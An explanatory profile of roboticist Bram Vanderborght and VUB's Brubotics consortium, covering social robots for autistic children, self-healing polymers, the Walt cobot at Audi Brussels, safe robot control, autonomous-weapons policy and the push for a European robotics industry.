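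DREAM's trials were large for the field. The studies in an earlier review, *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, had between 6 and 45 participants, with a median of 24. Results from other groups are mixed. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* combined five trials of humanoid robots, which included 151 autistic children in total. The average effect on social skills favoured the robots by 0.45 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from −0.52 to 1.42, so the robots may have helped a lot or made things worse.

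The best argument for the robot is therefore that a therapist who can get the same result with less effort could treat more children. DREAM's table of cameras was too elaborate for most schools and families, and the team adapted some of its exercises for a NAO that a carer controls from a tablet. The second trial suggests that a simpler system can work. To show that it also saves labour, researchers would have to count the hours adults spend on each child, including time spent setting up the robot and keeping it running.

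### Materials that close their own cuts

The work on self-healing robots grew out of SPEAR. Engineers usually build a robot to survive the hardest knock it might receive, which makes it heavier than its daily work requires. Vanderborght's team looked for a material that could break under an occasional overload and then heal. One early use was a mechanical fuse, a part that breaks first to protect the rest of the machine.

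Soft robots need such a material even more. Their flexible bodies absorb blows and make them safer to touch, but a sharp edge can cut them easily. Many move by filling chambers with air, as Lucy's muscles did, and a small hole is enough to stop them.

The VUB group used polymers with Diels-Alder bonds, named after the German chemists Otto Diels and Kurt Alder. These bonds form between two ring-shaped chemical groups, furan and maleimide, and link the building blocks of the material into a network. The reaction gives off heat and is reversible, so warming the material separates more of the groups and cooling lets them join again.

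A cut breaks many of these bonds, because they are weaker than the others in the network, and leaves loose furan and maleimide groups on both faces. To repair the cut, someone presses the faces together and warms the part. The heat opens more bonds, which lets the molecules move and fill the tiny gaps between the faces. As the part cools, the groups pair up again, including across the cut. Enough bonds stay closed during the treatment for the part to keep its shape. At a higher temperature, so many bonds open that the material flows, and a manufacturer can mould it into something else.

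This repair differs from gluing because the bonds across the cut are the same as those in the rest of the material. The polymer does not grow new tissue as an animal does, so it cannot replace a missing piece and can close a cut only where the two faces touch.

In 2017, Seppe Terryn, Vanderborght and three VUB colleagues published the best-known test of the idea in *Science Robotics*. They made a soft gripper, a soft hand and artificial muscles entirely from Diels-Alder polymers, damaged them with cuts and holes, and heated them to about 80 °C. After cooling, the parts recovered nearly all their performance, and the scars did not become weak spots. Terryn was the lead author and Vanderborght the last author. The work also depended on VUB's polymer chemists, including co-author Guy Van Assche, who had helped supervise a 2016 doctoral thesis on reversible polymer networks.

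The robots in these tests needed an outside source of heat to heal. Vanderborght then coordinated two European projects that took the work further. SHERO belonged to a programme for early-stage technologies, and SMART was a Marie Skłodowska-Curie training network. SMART trained 15 young researchers in materials science and robotics, according to CORDIS's *Self-healing soft robots lead the way in sustainability*.

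The materials scientists in SMART developed polymers that heal faster at room temperature. This removes the need for a heater but makes the material harder to design, because bonds that rearrange easily at that temperature can also let a part stretch out of shape under a steady load. Vanderborght told CORDIS that one of the main difficulties was keeping the materials' mechanical properties while preserving their ability to heal.

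A self-healing robot also has to detect damage. The SMART researchers used machine learning to do this and to predict how the materials would respond. Vanderborght's group continued this work with a self-healing sensor made of a conductive Diels-Alder polymer, which it described in a 2025 paper with Chen as lead author. The sensor locates pressure and damage using electrical impedance tomography, which sends small currents through the material and uses the resulting voltages to calculate where it has changed.

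Another result was a self-healing suction cup for vacuum grippers that closes when it has nothing to hold. When several cups share a pump, closing keeps any cup that misses the object from letting in air and making the pump work harder. Suction cups wear out and tear in ordinary factory use, so they are a more immediate market for the material than a complete soft robot.

Vanderborght also coordinated SHINTO, which continued the move towards products. The European Innovation Council funded it through its Transition programme, which helps researchers bring laboratory results closer to the market. Researchers from the SMART consortium also founded a company, Valence Technologies, which holds a patent on the self-healing technology HEALANT. CORDIS lists longer-lasting robots, less waste and lower maintenance costs as benefits of the SMART research, but gives no measurements. A self-healing material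 would have to last long enough and cost little enough to compete with cheap rubber parts that a technician can replace in minutes.

### RESSORT

On 18 August 2026, Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) announced RESSORT, a four-year project with 14 partners from seven countries. Vanderborght leads the project, and the European Union is funding it through Horizon Europe. Valence Technologies is contributing HEALANT, and VUB is working with the German company J. Schmalz on self-sealing suction cups and with the Belgian chip maker Melexis on touch sensors.

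The partners plan to build three demonstrators:

- A soft exosuit, which a patient wears for support during rehabilitation or everyday movement. It should adjust to the way each person moves.
- A robotic system that picks up fruit, vegetables, bread and other delicate food. Touch sensors should tell it how firmly to grip items of different shapes and sizes.
- A drone that can change shape to pass through a narrow gap and then stiffen again, for inspecting factories or damaged structures.

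With the drone, Vanderborght returns to the subject of his thesis, adjustable stiffness, now in the robot's body as well as its joints. A soft frame can squeeze through a gap, but a drone needs a fairly rigid one to hold its propellers steady.

According to VUB, soft robots remain largely in laboratories because of problems with durability, sensing, manufacturing and reliability. RESSORT's researchers hope to make the robots last longer with self-healing materials, and to reduce assembly by printing several materials in one piece. Cheaper touch sensors would help with control, since a soft body can bend almost anywhere and a few angle sensors in the joints cannot track its shape. These problems are connected, because a self-healing gripper outside a laboratory has to detect a cut, bring the edges together and stop work until the material is strong enough to use again.

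## Leading Brubotics: organisation, editorial offices, honours and public statements

Developing an exosuit like the one planned in RESSORT requires both engineers and people who understand rehabilitation. At VUB they work together in Brubotics, whose groups cover fields from mechanics and artificial intelligence to physiology, sociology and ageing.

Brubotics dates from 2015, according to the company directory Brandfetch, and began with money from the Flemish Industrial Research Fund. euRobotics, the European robotics association, describes it as a joint initiative of eight VUB groups. By about 2020, the Robotics & MultiBody Mechanics group, which had built Lucy, led the consortium, according to VUB's *Multi agent collaborative robots*.

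The year Vanderborght became head is less certain. He was leading Brubotics by spring 2025, according to the University of Antwerp's *Francqui Chair*. In March 2024, VUB introduced him only as a member, though he may already have been head.

The consortium had eight groups in 2020 and still had eight in March 2024, but it has since grown. VUB counts nine laboratories, with more than 20 professors and 150 researchers, for a grant that runs from 2025 to 2029. A 2026 profile on the events site b2match lists ten. Much of what Brubotics produces is therefore the work of professors other than Vanderborght.

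### Flanders Make, imec and a robot called Walt

From 2014 Vanderborght also managed a laboratory for flexible assembly at Flanders Make, a research centre for Flemish manufacturers. There he coordinated the proposal for a €1 million test facility where companies can use motion capture, force plates and physiological measurements to check how a job strains a worker's body. He gave up the post around the start of 2020 and became a scientific collaborator of imec, a research centre for chips and digital technology in Leuven.

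His group had already worked with imec on ClaXon, a project that put a cobot on the Audi Brussels assembly line. A cobot is a robot made to work beside people without a fence. ClaXon ran from January 2015 to December 2016 and included five companies, according to imec's *Audi Brussels Introduces Cobot Walt, a New Generation of Robot* (2017). An Jacobs of imec and VUB coordinated the research. Ilias El Makrini was lead author of the main paper, and Vanderborght was fourth of 14 authors.

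The factory had 550 robots in its body shop but only six on the assembly line, where the cars differed more and the materials were more delicate. Workers on the line used a glue gun to put two stripes of glue on the metal plates that support a car's roof rack, and the stripes came out uneven. *Working with Walt* (El Makrini, Elprama and colleagues, 2018) describes how the cobot took over the gluing.

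A worker still picked the unsorted plates out of a bin and set them on a cart in front of the robot. Because the factory was noisy, the worker gave Walt orders with hand gestures. Pointing left or right indicated the assembly line, two or four fingers meant a two-door or four-door car, and a thumbs-up confirmed the order. Walt used cameras to recognise the gestures, find the plates and check whether they had glue on them. It also had a head with eyes, and could nod or shake its head.

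The head came out of an earlier experiment in which factory workers used gestures to direct Baxter, another cobot, while a researcher operated it from a laptop. The workers enjoyed the task more, and were more willing to work with a cobot, when Baxter nodded, showed eyes and turned its head to follow its arm.

For Walt, the team had to use the only robot model that a German professional association had certified for work beside people. The robot's controller limited its speed and reach, padding softened any contact, and a sensitive skin stopped it when it touched someone. A plastic case covered the pointed glue gun. Walt did not rely on springs in its joints for safety, although such joints had been Vanderborght's main subject for a decade. ClaXon also produced software that, according to imec, made compliant robots 60 per cent more accurate, but accuracy alone would not have made such a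 robot acceptable for Audi's factory floor.

After Walt arrived, the number of cars that failed a flatness check fell by 15 per cent, and the factory used 20 per cent less glue for the same number of cars. El Makrini and colleagues do not give the number of cars or compare the line with one that had no cobot, so other changes in the factory may explain part of the improvement. They call the result cooperation rather than true collaboration. Belgium had no clear safety guideline for cobots, and the designers kept direct contact between worker and robot to a minimum.

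The researchers asked 42 Audi employees about robots. Most were positive, and 42 per cent thought a robot could never do their job, while 26 per cent thought one could do most or all of it. The most common worry was that there would be fewer jobs, at 23 per cent, although just as many people had no worries. The operators who later worked with Walt accepted it as part of the team, joked about it and took some pride in the new technology.

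The plant closed on 28 February 2025, with the loss of about 3,000 jobs. In September 2026 the property developer Heylen Warehouses agreed to buy the site, according to The Brussels Times' *Former Audi Brussels site to be transformed into business park* (2026). Heylen hopes to bring in at least as many jobs as were lost, over five to ten years.

### A gearbox that gives way

Brubotics has had more lasting commercial results with its own companies. These include Valence Technologies, which works on self-healing materials, Axiles Bionics, which grew out of the group's work on artificial ankles, and AILOS Robotics, which is developing a gearbox called R2poweR.

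The gearbox addresses the stiffness of geared joints, the problem that led the group to air muscles and springs. If the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, and its rotor has an inertia J, someone pushing the joint has to overcome an inertia of

N² J

At a ratio of 100 to 1, the rotor feels 10,000 times as heavy to turn as it would by itself, and gear friction adds to the resistance. Some designers therefore use quasi-direct drive, a strong motor with a low gear ratio. At 10 to 1 the factor is only 100, so the joint gives way easily, but the motor must be larger to supply the same torque.

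R2poweR is meant to combine the easy movement of quasi-direct drive with the high torque of stronger gearing. A better gearbox can reduce friction, but the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, still grows with the square of the gear ratio, so a robot with a high ratio needs a motor with a light rotor. VUB (2025) announced that AILOS had raised €3.5 million to move from the laboratory to the factory, in a round led by the investment funds QBIC and High-Tech Gründerfonds. The announcement included no measurements of torque or resistance.

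Pablo López García co-founded the company and is its chief executive. Vanderborght took part in the research, and FARI, a Brussels institute for artificial intelligence, lists a paper on the gearbox among his publications. In 2026 AILOS was a finalist for euRobotics' technology transfer award, and VUB congratulated Vanderborght, López García and Lucas Secades, a business developer at Brubotics.

### Editorial offices and honours

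Vanderborght has held a series of offices in the Robotics and Automation Society of IEEE, an international association of engineers. Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists these:

- editor-in-chief of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine*, until 2020
- vice-president for the Media Services Board, 2022–2023
- vice-president for the Publication Activities Board, 2024–2025
- co-editor-in-chief of the society's journal on robotics practice, from 2026

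An editor-in-chief picks themes for special issues, chooses the editors who send papers out for review, and makes the final decision on what is published. The vice-president for publications deals with the journals as a whole, including their rules and editors, and does not judge individual papers. These posts give Vanderborght some influence over what roboticists read, but not over which projects receive European money. The paper on Walt appeared in the magazine in 2018, while he was editor-in-chief. Journals normally ask a colleague to handle an editor's own papers.

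The newest post fits a complaint he made some years earlier. In *S03E05* of the Flemish technology podcast Radio Raccoons, recorded during the covid-19 pandemic, he said that researchers publish only positive results, although they could learn a great deal from what does not work. A journal about practice could publish reports of failed work as well.

He was also a member of the Young Academy, a Flemish body for early-career researchers, and a 2021–22 fellow of the Institute of Advanced Studies at Loughborough University in England, where the year's theme was "AI: Facts, Fictions, Futures". For 2024–25 he held a Francqui Chair at the University of Antwerp, one of the chairs the Francqui Foundation awards each year on the proposal of the universities. He was due to give his inaugural lecture on 29 April 2025.

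### Human values and military robots

Vanderborght has written about robots for the general public since 2008, when he published a Dutch-language book for children. A larger project, Homo Roboticus, held events in Brussels, Paris and New York on how to preserve human values in a world with many robots. The book *Homo Roboticus* (Jacobs, Tytgat and colleagues, 2019) answers 30 questions about people, robots and artificial intelligence, including whether robots will take people's work, should pay tax or may kill. Vanderborght is the last of the five people credited with the book.

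Explaining the project on Radio Raccoons, he said that robots are neither a utopia nor a disaster that simply happens to people, because people make them and can decide how to use them. He said that young white men, often single, design much of the technology and should consider whether it suits everyone else. He also thought ethical robots could set European manufacturers apart from competitors, while others saw ethical rules as an obstacle.

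He applied this to weapons and, according to Radio Raccoons, helped with Belgian legislation against the use of autonomous weapons, in which software decides whether someone lives or dies. His main argument was that the software cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier. The legislation does not cover development, because he believes the same basic technology goes into robots that kill and robots that help. He would still allow an automatic defence against a drone attack on a nuclear power station, and he thought machines might one day behave more ethically than frightened soldiers. His objection is therefore partly technical, and better software could weaken it. Someone who thinks a machine should never make such a decision would accept the power station exception less easily.

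He also wrote several opinion pieces against Belgium's purchase of F-35 fighter aircraft. He compared the F-35 to a Swiss army knife that does nothing properly, and preferred drones, which could also look for pollution in the North Sea.

### Safety, prices and jobs

In March 2024, shortly before he chaired a forum on sustainable robotics in Brussels, Vanderborght gave VUB a long interview about robots in daily life. He called safety the "number one challenge", since a robot shares a room with people and can hit them if it makes a mistake, unlike a chess program or a chatbot.

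His answer is to combine model-based control with artificial intelligence. Model-based control uses the laws of motion to calculate the forces that a movement needs, and engineers can prove mathematically that it stays stable. But nobody has a model of everything a robot may meet outside a laboratory. Vanderborght therefore wants a model-based foundation that prevents unsafe actions, with a layer of artificial intelligence on top that learns new tasks.

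Brubotics has worked on one way to build such a foundation, the explicit reference governor. It sits between whatever chooses the robot's target and the controller that moves the robot. Instead of passing on the target r at once, it passes on a temporary target v, which it moves towards r at the rate

v̇ = Δ ρ

Here ρ gives a safe direction towards r, and Δ is a safety margin, which measures how far the robot would stay from its limits if v stayed at its current value. v changes more slowly as the margin shrinks and stops when the margin reaches zero. The learning layer can therefore output an unsafe command without the robot breaking a limit.

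The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model and the sensors. An arm that moves at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 cm to stop, so it has to detect a hand from farther away than that. Vanderborght said that his group and imec were developing a skin that measures distance, which would let robots work faster near people. He also considered touch harder than sight or speech, because roboticists can borrow cameras and microphones from other industries but have to develop touch sensors themselves.

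He compared humanoid robots to Ferraris, built by hand and extremely expensive, and predicted that mass production would make them as affordable as ordinary cars. The price has fallen faster than this comparison suggested. In October 2025 the robot maker 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid, at $20,000, which is less than many new cars cost, though it is less clear what such a robot can do.

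Vanderborght took up that question in an opinion piece for the Belgian newspaper *De Tijd*, around the time of a large robotics conference in Vienna in June 2026. He noted that robotics companies had raised $40.7 billion in 2025, or 9 per cent of all venture capital, but he did not expect a "ChatGPT moment" in which humanoids suddenly become general assistants. He cited Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who considers it wishful thinking that robots will learn dexterity by watching videos of people, since a video does not show how hard a hand is pressing.

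He expects a range of humanoids with different specialities, much as there are city cars, vans and sports cars. This complicates his forecast about price, because mass production saves money by making many copies of the same machine. His view that even limited robots can be useful is easier to defend, since people buy robot vacuum cleaners that cannot climb stairs.

Vanderborght said in 2024 that robots would work with people and not take their jobs. In a care home, for example, they could deliver meals and medication, leaving staff more time for residents. The closure of Audi Brussels is weak evidence either way. Audi blamed falling orders for its large electric cars, so robots did not cause the loss of 3,000 jobs, but a cobot that improved quality could not prevent it.

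Alin Albu-Schäffer, a German roboticist and co-author of the 2013 actuator review, put the matter differently in September 2026, when he told VUB that 20 million people in Europe would retire over the next decade and that replacing even half of them with robots would create a market for 10 million machines. Replacing a worker who retires puts nobody out of a job, but it removes an opening for someone younger, which matters if enough people want the work. The uses Vanderborght lists, including care and agriculture, are in fields with too few workers, so the two views are compatible there, but they are harder to reconcile in a factory where people still apply for the jobs.

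### Robots in the European Parliament

Albu-Schäffer works at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and coordinates euROBIN, a network of robotics laboratories that began in June 2022 with European funding. Vanderborght leads VUB's part in it. At the end of the four-year project, he organised a week in Brussels for more than 80 researchers, who prepared their robots at VUB for a demonstration in the European Parliament on 2 September 2026.

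The European Commission's *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026) had promised 20 to 30 robots, but 15 performed for about 170 guests, according to DLR's *AI-powered robotics in Europe* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hosted the event. Four robots cleared a breakfast table together, without a human operator, and put the things in the dishwasher, cupboard and fridge. Others dismantled laptops or delivered parcels. The researchers had rehearsed at VUB, where they stood ready to correct errors, so the demonstration did not show how often the robots would fail in an unfamiliar kitchen.

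Afterwards Vanderborght told VUB that the researchers had written an open letter asking Europe to help turn research into companies more quickly. He suggested Europe could require foreign-made robots to meet European rules and values on safety and privacy, which would give its own industry a chance to develop. He said the ambition was for a third of all robots to be European.

One argument for this is security, because a household robot carries cameras and microphones into private rooms and Albu-Schäffer does not want it to be able to spy for other countries. Another is that Europe has already lost control of some of its main manufacturers. In 2024 Vanderborght named ABB, Siemens and KUKA as European strengths, but noted that KUKA was by then largely Chinese. Speakers at the Parliament pointed out that ABB's robotics business had since gone to Japanese owners, according to IIT's *Intelligent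 robotics as the EU’s next strategic market*.

The organisers' economic case is weaker. They want a robotics industry as large as today's car industry within 10 to 15 years. But Albu-Schäffer's 10 million robots, spread over ten years, come to one million a year. People and companies in the European Union buy more than ten million new cars a year. If a robot costs as much as a car, the market in his example would be about a tenth the size of the car market. Exports and other kinds of robot would have to make up the rest.

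The proposal on safety and privacy also needs more detail. Any machine sold in the European Union must already meet EU safety law, wherever it was made, and EU privacy law covers the personal data a robot collects there. Better enforcement would protect users, but a competent Chinese or American company could comply and keep selling. Rules that only European companies could easily meet would protect those companies at their customers' expense. Industry bodies have opposed separate rules for each region. IFR's *Barcelona Declaration on Robotics and Automation 2026* (2026) asks governments to support international standards instead.

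The target of one third is hard to judge without knowing what counts as a European robot. Several years earlier, Radio Raccoons had stated the same share as a fact. Its example was Pepper, a robot that a French company developed before a Japanese one bought it. "European" could mean designed in Europe, built there or made by a European-owned company, and Pepper would meet only some of these definitions.

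Advocates of more support for European robotics disagree about where the money should go. euRobotics' *Vienna Statement urges recognition of essential role of robotics* (2026) dismisses humanoids that do housework as "entertaining distractions" from needs such as food security, energy and infrastructure maintenance. In Science|Business' *Robotics should drive Europe’s resilience strategy* (2026), Nabil Belbachir, Brando Benifei and Anita Krohn call for a European fund to protect important manufacturers. They also warn that Europe spent tens of billions of euros on battery factories, most of which are now bankrupt because Europe had not first built up the suppliers and expertise around them.

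Vanderborght has an interest in the outcome, because European grants have paid for much of his research since 2014 and VUB offered to help build the industry that he was asking Europe to support. Albu-Schäffer and most of the others behind the demonstration are in a similar position. Their knowledge of the technology makes them good judges of what robots can do, but not of how many people will buy one. The organisers also want a European programme to create a market for robots, and orders from hospitals and factories would test demand more directly than further research grants.
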